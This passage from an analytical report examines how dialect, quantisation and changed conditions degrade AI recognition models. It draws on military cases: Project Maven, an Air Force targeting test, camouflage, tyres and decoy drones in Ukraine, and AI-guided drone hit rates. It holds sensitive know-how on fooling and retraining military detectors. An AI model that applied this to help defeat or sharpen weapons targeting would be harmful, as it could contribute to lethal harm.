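However, a model may understand a dialect that it can't identify. Opus 4.1 identified Canadian English correctly only 33% of the time, but it probably understands most Canadians. Oh and colleagues argue that a wrong identification can lead to a wrong reply, for example when a British shopper asks for "pants" and means underwear. They did not measure how often this happens.

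Srivastava and Chiang's test is closer to a military task, because the model had to recognise a request. They trained a simple classifier on Llama-2-7B's internal activity for standard German requests, then tested it on dialects. Accuracy was 94.2% for standard German, 67.6% for South Tyrolean, 62.8% for Bavarian and 53.0% for Swiss German. These losses are far larger than most in *Trans-EnV*, but that could be because the model is small, its German training was limited or these dialects are further from the standard language.

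### What further training recovers

Training on dialect can greatly improve benchmark accuracy. When Oh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on conversations they had generated, its accuracy on the shortest test conversations rose from about 30% to about 90%, higher than any of the much larger models tested without this training. On the task of choosing a suitable reply, training on 1.2% of the data gave 47% accuracy, and training on 10% gave 93%.

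The gain was much smaller on text that people had written or spoken. Accuracy rose from 38.9% to 58.3% on samples from the International Corpus of English, a collection of texts and transcripts from many countries. The 90% is a best case, as with the fog-trained detectors, because the same rules generated both the training and test conversations. The 19-point gain on real language still shows that the model learned something beyond those rules.

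In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on the same corpus (about 20 million tokens from 18 varieties of English) and then on general instructions. The table gives scores before and after both steps. The first two columns are for the same language tasks in standard English and African American English, respectively.

| Model | Standard English | African American English | Identifying British or American English |
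|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 / 64.0 | 56.1 / 65.6 | 56.4 / 64.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9 / 49.3 | 43.2 / 43.8 | 38.9 / 59.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.8 / 50.8 | 52.8 / 43.7 | 59.4 / 26.4 |

Qwen's 12-point gap between standard and African American English disappeared, partly because it got worse at standard English. Llama improved mainly at identifying language varieties. Gemma, the smallest, got worse at everything in the table. Its size may not be the reason, because it was the only one of the three that had already been trained to follow instructions, and further training on raw text may have undone some of that. An army that retrains a small model on its own slang should therefore check that the model still works on ordinary language.

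It may be impossible to collect even 20 million tokens of text in a low-resource dialect. Srivastava and Chiang used no dialect text for training. They added, removed, replaced or swapped letters in some of the words on ordinary German, Italian and Arabic web pages, and continued training Llama-2-7B on the result. Accuracy on German dialect requests rose from 61.1% to 71.2%, which recovers about 30% of the accuracy lost to dialect, and accuracy on standard German did not fall. Training on unaltered web pages raised dialect accuracy to 65.4%, so over 40% of the gain came from more German text.

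The altered letters helped most where the spelling differed most. The score for Swiss German rose to 60.0% with them but did not improve with ordinary pages. This method might also help with messages soldiers type in a hurry. It is less suited to transcripts, where the errors are usually real words in the wrong places.

### Quantisation outside English

Language models on edge devices often store each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16. Developers usually check the effect on performance in English, so they could miss larger drops in the languages of allies, opponents or local civilians.

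*How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad study of quantisation's effect across languages, and tested models of 8 to 103 billion parameters. In the largest model, quantisation lowered scores by an average of 0.7% in languages with Latin script and 1.9% in others, such as Arabic and Japanese. The smallest model lost 3.0% and 3.7%, so the gap between the two groups was slightly narrower. At 8 bits, the models of 8 and 35 billion parameters lost nothing on average.

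On difficult, realistic prompts, human raters put the loss from 4-bit storage at 16.0% in Japanese and 16.6% in French, far above the 1.7% and 0.3% measured by automatic tests. The raters found no advantage for French over Japanese. These large losses are a reason to distrust any claim that compression is harmless if it relies only on multiple-choice tests.

A more recent paper, *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (Soualhi, 2026), tested models small enough for a phone or a light laptop. It used exam questions in eight languages to test versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 with about 2 and 4 billion parameters. Each question has ten possible answers, so guessing would score 10%. The table gives accuracy at 16 bits, then at 4 bits, for four of the languages.

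| Model | English | Russian | Arabic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 2 billion | 57.3 / 52.4 | 51.4 / 44.7 | 36.9 / 36.2 | 35.9 / 30.4 |
| Gemma 4, 4 billion | 65.5 / 61.2 | 58.5 / 52.9 | 48.6 / 37.2 | 49.2 / 42.0 |
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion | 50.3 / 44.9 | 23.6 / 7.5 | 34.7 / 27.2 | 11.1 / 1.2 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion | 66.0 / 66.2 | 61.2 / 62.8 | 55.4 / 52.7 | 29.9 / 23.0 |

The four models lost an average of 3.6 points in English, 5.6 in Arabic, 6.7 in Russian and 7.4 in Swahili, but the pattern depends heavily on the model. The larger Gemma lost 11 points in Arabic, while the larger Qwen lost 3 in Arabic and gained slightly in Russian.

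The average losses in Hindi (2.7 points) and Yoruba (3.9) look small only because several models were already scoring near or below chance. A score far below 10% usually means the model has stopped giving valid answers. The smaller Qwen's collapse in Russian may therefore be partly a failure to answer in the right format rather than a loss of knowledge, though either would be equally unhelpful to a user.

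Over all eight languages, the smaller models lost an average of 5.8 points and the larger ones 4.1. This supports the claim that quantisation harms small models more, though the test covered only two sizes from each of two families. The larger model was still usually the better choice. At 4 bits, the larger Gemma beat the smaller one at 16 bits in all eight languages, and the larger Qwen did so in seven. A model with 4 billion parameters at 4 bits also takes up about half as much space as one with 2 billion at 16 bits. The larger object detectors tested by Karimov and colleagues did not have such a clear advantage in noise.

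At 3 bits, the difference between languages appears to grow. In *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, Thomas (2026) tested models with fewer than 4 billion parameters and found that perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next token, worsened two to four times as much in other languages as in English. Thomas then trained a correction for each language, which added only 0.12% to the number of parameters. The corrections recovered 70–83% of the perplexity loss for languages with non-Latin scripts, but only 17–28% of the loss in accuracy on exam questions.

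One possible cause is calibration, which often uses English sample text. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) reports that multilingual samples improved perplexity from 14.88 to 14.64, a gain of less than 2%. Soualhi used a method that needs no sample text and still found uneven losses, so English samples can't be the whole explanation. None of these four studies tested dialect or military jargon, and their results for whole languages may not carry over to rare words within English.

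### Whether size or training data matters more

Soualhi's 16-bit scores contain evidence for both. The smaller Gemma scored 8 points below the larger one in English and 13 below it in Swahili. The smaller Qwen scored 16 points below the larger one in English and 38 below it in Russian. If both sizes in a family learned from similar text, these gaps support the capacity argument, because the smaller models fell further behind in languages less common in their training data.

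However, model family could matter more than size. The Gemma model with 2 billion parameters scored 35.9 in Swahili and 49.2 in Hindi, while the Qwen model with 4 billion scored 29.9 and 3.6. Differences in training data are a likely reason, though the two families also split text into tokens differently. Qwen's Hindi score is so low that it may mostly reflect invalid answers.

In the dialect experiment by Oh and colleagues, training raised Qwen3-8B from well below the largest models to well above them on the generated conversations. This is the clearest case of training making up for size. The larger of the two models the team trained has only 12 billion parameters, so the experiment does not show how the largest models would have scored after the same training.

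EdgeRunner 20B is weaker evidence for the same idea. FitzGerald and colleagues compared it with GPT-5 on the military tests but did not publish scores for the original gpt-oss-20b, which may have been nearly as good before training on the 1.6 million records. An army could separate the effects of size and training by testing a small and a large model on its own messages, each with and without training on the previous month's messages. If the trained models' advantage shrank over the following months, the rate of decline would also show how quickly the jargon was changing.

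## What military trials and the war in Ukraine have shown

Armed forces publish few results from tests of their own recognition models. Most figures in press reports come from two American cases, an Air Force test that became public in 2021 and Project Maven. Some of these figures have changed as they were repeated. The war in Ukraine has produced a lot of footage and many claims about what fools AI, but few measurements.

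### The Air Force test

The Air Force figures come from Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, whose account the news site Defense One published in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental program had done well at spotting a single surface-to-surface missile viewed at a slant. It then had to find several missiles using data from a different sensor, which viewed them from almost directly above. Simpson put its accuracy on the new data at "maybe about 25 percent".

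The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the test can't show how much each contributed. The angle alone could have caused a large drop in accuracy. In Shaya's radar tests, accuracy fell from above 80% to 26% when the nearest training images were 45° away.

Simpson was more worried about the program's confidence. He said it was confident that it was right 90% of the time. If he meant that its average confidence score was 90%, the scores were about 65 points too high. He may instead have meant that it gave a confident answer in 90% of cases, which would be nearly as bad. Either way, sending low-confidence detections to an analyst would have caught few of the errors. This kind of failure isn't inevitable, because other models, such as the street detector that Mahin and colleagues tested at night, have kept accurate confidence scores in new conditions.

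Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. His account omits the number of images, the size of the model, whether the program ran on an aircraft or a server, and how many answers it could choose from. An accuracy of 25% would be worse than random guessing if there were two possible answers, but ten times better if there were 40.

Later reports changed some details. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* changed the target to a surface-to-air missile. In 2026, Air Force Times wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", which sounds like field use, but Simpson had described a test.

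### Project Maven's tanks

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone video, and later took in satellite images and other data. Its best-known figures come from the reporter Katrina Manson. In Bloomberg's podcast *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project* (2024), the presenter reports that people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank about 84% of the time, while Maven did so closer to 60% of the time. Experts had told Manson that Maven's rate could fall as low as 30% when the image contained snow or cloud, or when the software was looking for a new type of object.

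Other publications then repeated the numbers in different words. The table compares the podcast with York's *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (2024), *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* from the education company DeepLearning.AI, and the 2026 report in Air Force Times.

| Account | What Maven had to identify | People | Maven | Maven in harder conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
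| Bloomberg | A tank | 84% | Closer to 60% | As low as 30% with snow, cloud or a new type of object |
| York | A tank | 84% | Closer to 60% | 30% in snow |
| *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* | Objects | 84% | About 60% | Lower outside deserts, no figure |
| Air Force Times | Objects | 84% | Roughly 60% | Below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility |

Bloomberg gathered the figures, so its wording is the best guide. The 84% and 60% apply to tanks, not to objects in general. The 30% is a low point for several conditions, not an average for snow. Air Force Times attributes the 30% to Pentagon data, and the podcast attributes it to experts. Some of the differences may come from a magazine story that Manson also wrote about Maven.

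None of the four accounts gives the number of images, the type of camera, the size of the models or how the testers counted correct answers. "Identifying a tank 60% of the time" sounds like recall, which means little without the number of false alarms. A system that finds 60 of 100 tanks is useful if it raises five false alarms, but if it raises 500, it may take up more of analysts' time than it saves.

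The accounts also don't report how well people did in snow. If the analysts' accuracy fell from 84% to, say, 45%, the snow was probably hiding many of the tanks, and no model could have found them all. If it stayed at 84%, the model was missing tanks that people could still identify. The fog experiments avoided this problem only because the researchers controlled exactly how much light reached the camera.

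Manson gave newer figures in her 2026 book on Maven and in interviews about it. She told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in desert conditions fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of her book, puts the earlier success rate in Afghanistan at 70%. In Ukraine, the algorithms failed to recognise objects in snow and could not tell intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off. Detection scores there fell to 10–30% and started to recover after the software companies retrained the algorithms on new images.

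As in the Air Force test, several things changed at once, in this case the vehicles, the background and sometimes the weather. All the Maven figures come from one reporter, so the later ones do not independently confirm the earlier ones. Manson adds that the Maven team found it hard to judge its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance, which makes it unclear how anyone arrived at the 84%.

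Evidence on false alarms is limited. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine. At that rate, analysts would have to dismiss 1,000 false detections over an area 10 kilometres by 10.

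Maven has also found things that people missed or were slow to see. Kraus relates that during a raid in Maven's early days, an algorithm picked out someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed. On another occasion, an analyst took 40 seconds to see a shepherd walking towards the target of a planned drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. A detector that scores lower than a person on average can still be useful, because the two can miss different things and the software can search far more ground.

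Most of this evidence is not about edge models. In Ukraine, Maven ran up cloud-computing bills of $1 million a month, which suggests that it used large servers. Its team did try to adapt algorithms to run on drones, training them on images of Chinese ships. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that the algorithms sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer, but that the effort "fell flat to some extent". She gives mainly practical reasons: the software was hard to fit onto many kinds of drone, algorithms arrived late, and companies preferred their own. On some boats, a drop of sea spray on the lens could interrupt tracking, a problem due more to relying on one camera than to model size.

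### Tyres on aircraft

In 2023, satellite images showed car tyres on the wings and bodies of Russian Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at the Engels-2 air base. Later pictures showed tyres on other types of aircraft. Observers have only inferred what the tyres were for.

The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* argues that Russia put tyres on its aircraft to confuse missiles whose seekers compare infrared images with a stored library of targets. Ukraine had received Storm Shadow and SCALP missiles with such seekers, and was using a version of its own Neptune missile that reportedly had one too. Some observers thought the tyres might protect the aircraft from drones.

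The article treats a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as confirmation. At a public discussion in 2024, she said that if you put tyres on top of a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Moore was giving an example of why soldiers need to be able to retrain models. She gave no test result and did not address what Russian commanders intended. A missile that matches images against a library may react differently from a neural network trained on thousands of photographs. Her claim is plausible because Stein and colleagues measured a 34% loss from camouflage on ground vehicles, but nobody in these accounts compared detection of the same aircraft with and without tyres.

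### Striped trucks

Pictures of Russian military vehicles painted with black-and-white stripes appeared in 2026, as Ukraine was stepping up drone attacks on supply trucks up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Ukraine's drones included the American-made Hornet, which reportedly costs $6,000. RFE/RL asked two outside experts what the paint might do.

Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, said a detector learns to associate colours, patterns and textures with a label. Forest green and the letter Z, which Russian forces paint on vehicles, would be obvious cues. If the stripes were absent from the training images, he said, they would certainly affect the detector. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, agreed that the paint could make a truck look too different from the images a classifier had learned from, although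 a person would still easily recognise it.

De Cubber also explained why developers can't just make the detector less strict. The roads under attack carry civilian traffic too, and a detector trained to find military buses must not flag school buses. The more narrowly a detector defines a military truck, the more easily a coat of paint can make it miss one. A looser definition would find more of the repainted trucks, but would also flag more civilian ones.

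Both experts based their views on how detectors work, not on tests of the Hornet's software. *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), a page from Humphreys's own laboratory, the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab, overstates the case. It says experts confirmed that the stripes can mislead some systems, whereas RFE/RL wrote only that they "may be able" to.

Any effect of the stripes would also depend on which part of the attack uses AI. According to RFE/RL, a Hornet operator reportedly selects an object that the software may have flagged, and the drone then dives on it. Stripes could stop the software from flagging the truck, but the operator might still notice and select it. The software would then only have to follow the same patch of the image from frame to frame, which bold stripes might make easier.

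A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative that supports military technology, told RFE/RL that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting. He declined to give details and said that a human always authorises the strike. One truck had already appeared with a swirling pattern instead of stripes. This is good evidence that Russian units are experimenting, but it doesn't show whether they changed the pattern because the stripes had failed, because the stripes had worked and needed refreshing, or because a different crew painted the truck.

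Ukrainian drone units could use footage they probably already have to measure how the stripes affect detection. They would need to run one detector on striped and plain trucks of the same type, filmed at similar distances and in similar light, and compare its recall for the two groups. Counting destroyed trucks would be a poorer test, because crews with striped trucks might also drive at different times or take different roads.

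### Decoy drones

Since 2024, Russia has mixed unarmed decoy drones into its attacks on Ukraine. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes two kinds, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar waves strongly back towards their source. This gives a small, cheap drone a radar echo close to that of an armed Shahed. According to media reports, about half of the drones in an attack are decoys.

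The decoys cost less than $10,000 each, whereas a Western surface-to-air missile costs at least several hundred thousand. If 50 decoys cross the border and each draws one $500,000 missile, the defender spends $25 million on targets that cost less than $500,000 in total. Both sides build decoys because of this price difference, and decoys would make sense even if no AI were involved. Ukraine has responded with cheaper interceptors, such as the $2,500 Sting, which reduce the attacker's advantage without requiring the defender to tell decoys from real drones.

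Maurin argues that armies should now aim deception at automated systems as well as at commanders. He took part in the fighting at Pokrovsk, where he made a fake radio call for help from a trench in January 2025. Two Russian soldiers came out to check, apparently with a prisoner, which revealed that Russian forces already held the position. The call deceived human soldiers, but Maurin describes the effect on automated classifiers as "my proposal, not an observed result". He founded a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

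He expects a new decoy signature to work best at first, because a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to recognise the fake. Decoy drones may be easier to label than dummy tanks, since defenders can inspect the wreckage of those that come down. But if a decoy and a real drone produce nearly identical radar echoes, labels won't help, and an air-defence crew may need a camera, a microphone or the drone's flight path to tell them apart.

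### Hit rates with AI guidance

In Ukraine, pilots steer small first-person-view (FPV) drones by watching live video from the drone's camera. Russian jamming often breaks the link between pilot and drone in the last part of the flight. A guidance module on the drone lets the pilot pick the target from a distance and steers the drone towards it if the link fails. According to Trench Art, short-range FPV drones began to receive such modules on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range attack drones followed in 2026.

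These modules are edge devices. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells one for about $70, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025). The most widely quoted success rates come from CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 think-tank report by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. The table compares them with figures for The Fourth Law's modules from DroneXL, UNITED24 Media and RBC-Ukraine.

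| Source | What the figure covers | Without AI guidance | With AI guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Drones with autonomous navigation | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| DroneXL | Preliminary data from one brigade | 20% | 80% |
| UNITED24 Media | Claim by the manufacturer's chief executive | Not given | 2–4 times as effective |
| RBC-Ukraine | First test launches by a frontline unit | Not given | 10 of 10 |
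| RBC-Ukraine | First combat strikes by another brigade | Not given | About half of 20 |

Bondar describes the improvement as three- to fourfold. That fits a starting rate of 20%, but from 10% the improvement would be seven- or eightfold. She also cautions that precision is not very high, so the success rate depends on how close a strike must land to count.

The two results from RBC-Ukraine suggest that combat is harder than testing. If every launch in a group had the same chance of hitting, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate would be 69% to 100% in the tests (ten hits out of ten) and 27% to 73% in combat (ten out of 20). Chance alone would seldom produce so large a gap. The combat brigade may have faced different targets, weather and jamming, or its pilots may still have been learning to use the module.

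High hit rates don't show that a model recognises unfamiliar vehicles well. Suppose a pilot hits 80% of targets when the radio link holds, but jamming cuts the link on three flights out of four and all of those miss. The overall hit rate is 20%. A module that completed the interrupted flights as accurately as the pilot would raise it to 80%, the same improvement that the brigade reported. The pilot would still have to recognise the target despite any new paint, branches or added armour. Bondar similarly attributes the improvement to autonomous navigation, which removes the need for constant manual control and stable communications.

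Distribution shift can still degrade a tracker's performance. DroneXL attributes the brigade's results to better tracking through shadows and tree cover, where simpler software that locks onto a patch of pixels would lose the target. But a drone operator from Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting his unit had tested was "still raw, unfinished tech" and did badly with vehicles moving over uneven ground. As a vehicle bounces and turns, its image changes quickly, so the tracker has to check many times a second whether it is still following the same object.

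A fair comparison would have the same crews fly with and without the module, against similar targets and under similar jamming, and count every launch. The manufacturer has a reason to publish good results, and a brigade that has just bought modules may first use them on the targets they suit best.

### Claims that AI sees through camouflage

Some reports claim that AI makes camouflage less useful. Lenta.ru's *Влияние дронов с ИИ на маскировку в зоне СВО оценили* (2026) repeats a Russian Telegram channel's claim that Russian drones can now find vehicles under trees. The channel cited a video of a strike on a Ukrainian armoured car that carried a rocket launcher and stood beneath foliage. It said the software no longer needs a complete outline because it can combine small geometric details, recognisable parts, movement and changes between frames.

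The explanation is reasonable for moving vehicles. A moving vehicle shifts against the branches in front of it, so several frames together can reveal more of it than any single frame. A parked vehicle does not provide this clue. The video shows one success, and the channel gave no success rate. Viewers also cannot tell from the strike alone whether software or a person found the vehicle.

The CSIS report also states that AI software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. It says drones recognise targets at about 1 kilometre on average in combat and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions, compared with 300 metres earlier. But it adds that the models need continuous updates with real-world data as opponents change their methods.

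Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, gave a much lower estimate. He told Military Times, in the report that Air Force Times carried, that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets", because they are all camouflaged. He thinks it suits large offensives, in which vehicles move without cover. No published data supports his figure, but he builds semi-autonomous drones, so he has no obvious commercial reason to make the technology look weak.

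Both accounts could be true. If drones passed 1,000 hidden vehicles, a detector that found only 40% of them would still produce hundreds of videos of successful strikes. Nobody posts videos of the 600 vehicles the detector missed, but an army would also have to know about those to judge it.

### Combat footage as training data

The war has eased the shortage of military images. DroneXL (2026) reports that Ukrainian forces recorded 819,737 video-confirmed drone strikes in 2025, including about 62,000 on light vehicles and 29,000 on heavy armour. By comparison, Stein and colleagues trained their detector on 24 photographs of each vehicle type. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train AI for drones on 500,000 hours of footage from the war.

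Ukraine has already used its own recordings this way. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Ukrainian developers retrained publicly available AI models on frontline data and installed them on a variety of drones. The hit rates Breaking Defense gives come from the CSIS report, so they do not isolate the benefit of the retraining.

The archives are large, but much of their footage is repetitive. At 25 frames a second, 500,000 hours of video contain 45 billion frames, but neighbouring frames are almost identical. Keeping only one frame every ten seconds would still leave 180 million images. If a person needed half a minute to draw and check the boxes in each, labelling them all would take 1.5 million hours, so developers have to choose a small part to label. The best selection would include many images of snow, dusk and nets, and many from poor-quality video, all of which may be rare in the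 archives.

Strike videos are also biased because they show vehicles that somebody found and attacked, so the best-hidden vehicles are missing. A detector trained and tested only on such footage could score well and still miss vehicles with effective camouflage. Surveillance video in which nobody saw a target at the time would help fill this gap if later evidence, such as tracks or a vehicle driving out, shows where one was standing.

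Large datasets haven't always led to accurate models. In 2023, the US military began a major effort to gather images of Chinese vessels. Its algorithms became good enough to demonstrate to the top US general, but Manson told The Wire China that they are still less accurate than anyone would want, despite an enormous amount of data.

### How long it takes to retrain

When vehicles start to look different, an army has to notice the change, collect and label new images, retrain the model and load the new version onto its drones. In the 2024 discussion, Moore gave a hypothetical case in which this took six months and the opponent replaced the tyres with something else the next day.

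The first step, noticing that a detector has failed, can be harder than it may seem. A detector that fails to recognise a striped truck usually reports nothing, so its output contains no warning. Someone has to see the truck on video, or notice that detections have fallen while traffic has not.

The number of images needed for the next steps depends on the model and how much it has already learned. Humphreys spoke of thousands of images of painted vehicles. *Point, click, destroy* gives a figure of up to 10,000 accurately labelled images for training a single Maven algorithm. At a minute per image, 10,000 labels take about 167 hours, so ten people could finish in a little over two working days. Collecting the pictures may take longer, especially if only a few vehicles have the new paint. As a shortcut, Stein and colleagues edited camouflage into existing photographs, with some success.

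Moore wants soldiers in the field to label new images themselves and send them off for retraining, because soldiers see changes first. One risk is inconsistent labelling. Maven's team had this problem when it first used volunteers from the armed services, some of whom got so fed up that they wrote swear words on the images. Commercial labelling firms then did the work with varying success. The US agency that now oversees part of Maven has a labelling contract worth $700 million.

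Maven's work for Ukraine in 2022 offers the nearest thing to a timetable for retraining. In the Carnegie podcast with Bateman, Manson describes officials calling Microsoft and Amazon and having algorithms retrained "overnight" on satellite images of the Russian tank column outside Kyiv. She told The Wire China that detection scores "took time" to recover. Both can be true if a single training run took a night but recovery required several rounds of new images, labels and runs. According to Kraus, the 18th Airborne Corps had overcome some early technical difficulties and was frequently passing suggested targets to Ukraine by May, about ten weeks after the invasion began. Those difficulties may have included much besides retraining.

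Bloomberg reports that the Maven platform went through more than 50 rounds of improvement in its first ten months of supporting Ukraine, roughly one every six days. This figure covers the whole platform, including its maps and data feeds, so the recognition models may have changed less often. Brave1 gave no figure for how quickly Ukraine adapts its drones to new camouflage.

How quickly a detector must be retrained depends on how long each disguise stays in use. If a paint pattern lasts 60 days and retraining takes 14, the detector is up to date for 46 of the 60 days, or 77% of the time. If retraining takes six months, the detector never catches up. This calculation slightly overstates the advantage of repainting, because old patterns remain on many trucks after new ones appear, and a detector trained on stripes and swirls may cope better with the next design. Repainting a fleet also means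 work on every truck, whereas one retrained model can be installed on thousands of drones.

The new model must also be installed on each drone, a step Maven did not have to repeat for every aircraft when its models ran on central servers. Engineers must convert and retest the model for each type of processor. Updating attack drones may be easier in one respect, because armies use them up quickly and can install the new model in the next batch. Drones already boxed near the front would fly with the old model unless someone updated them by hand.
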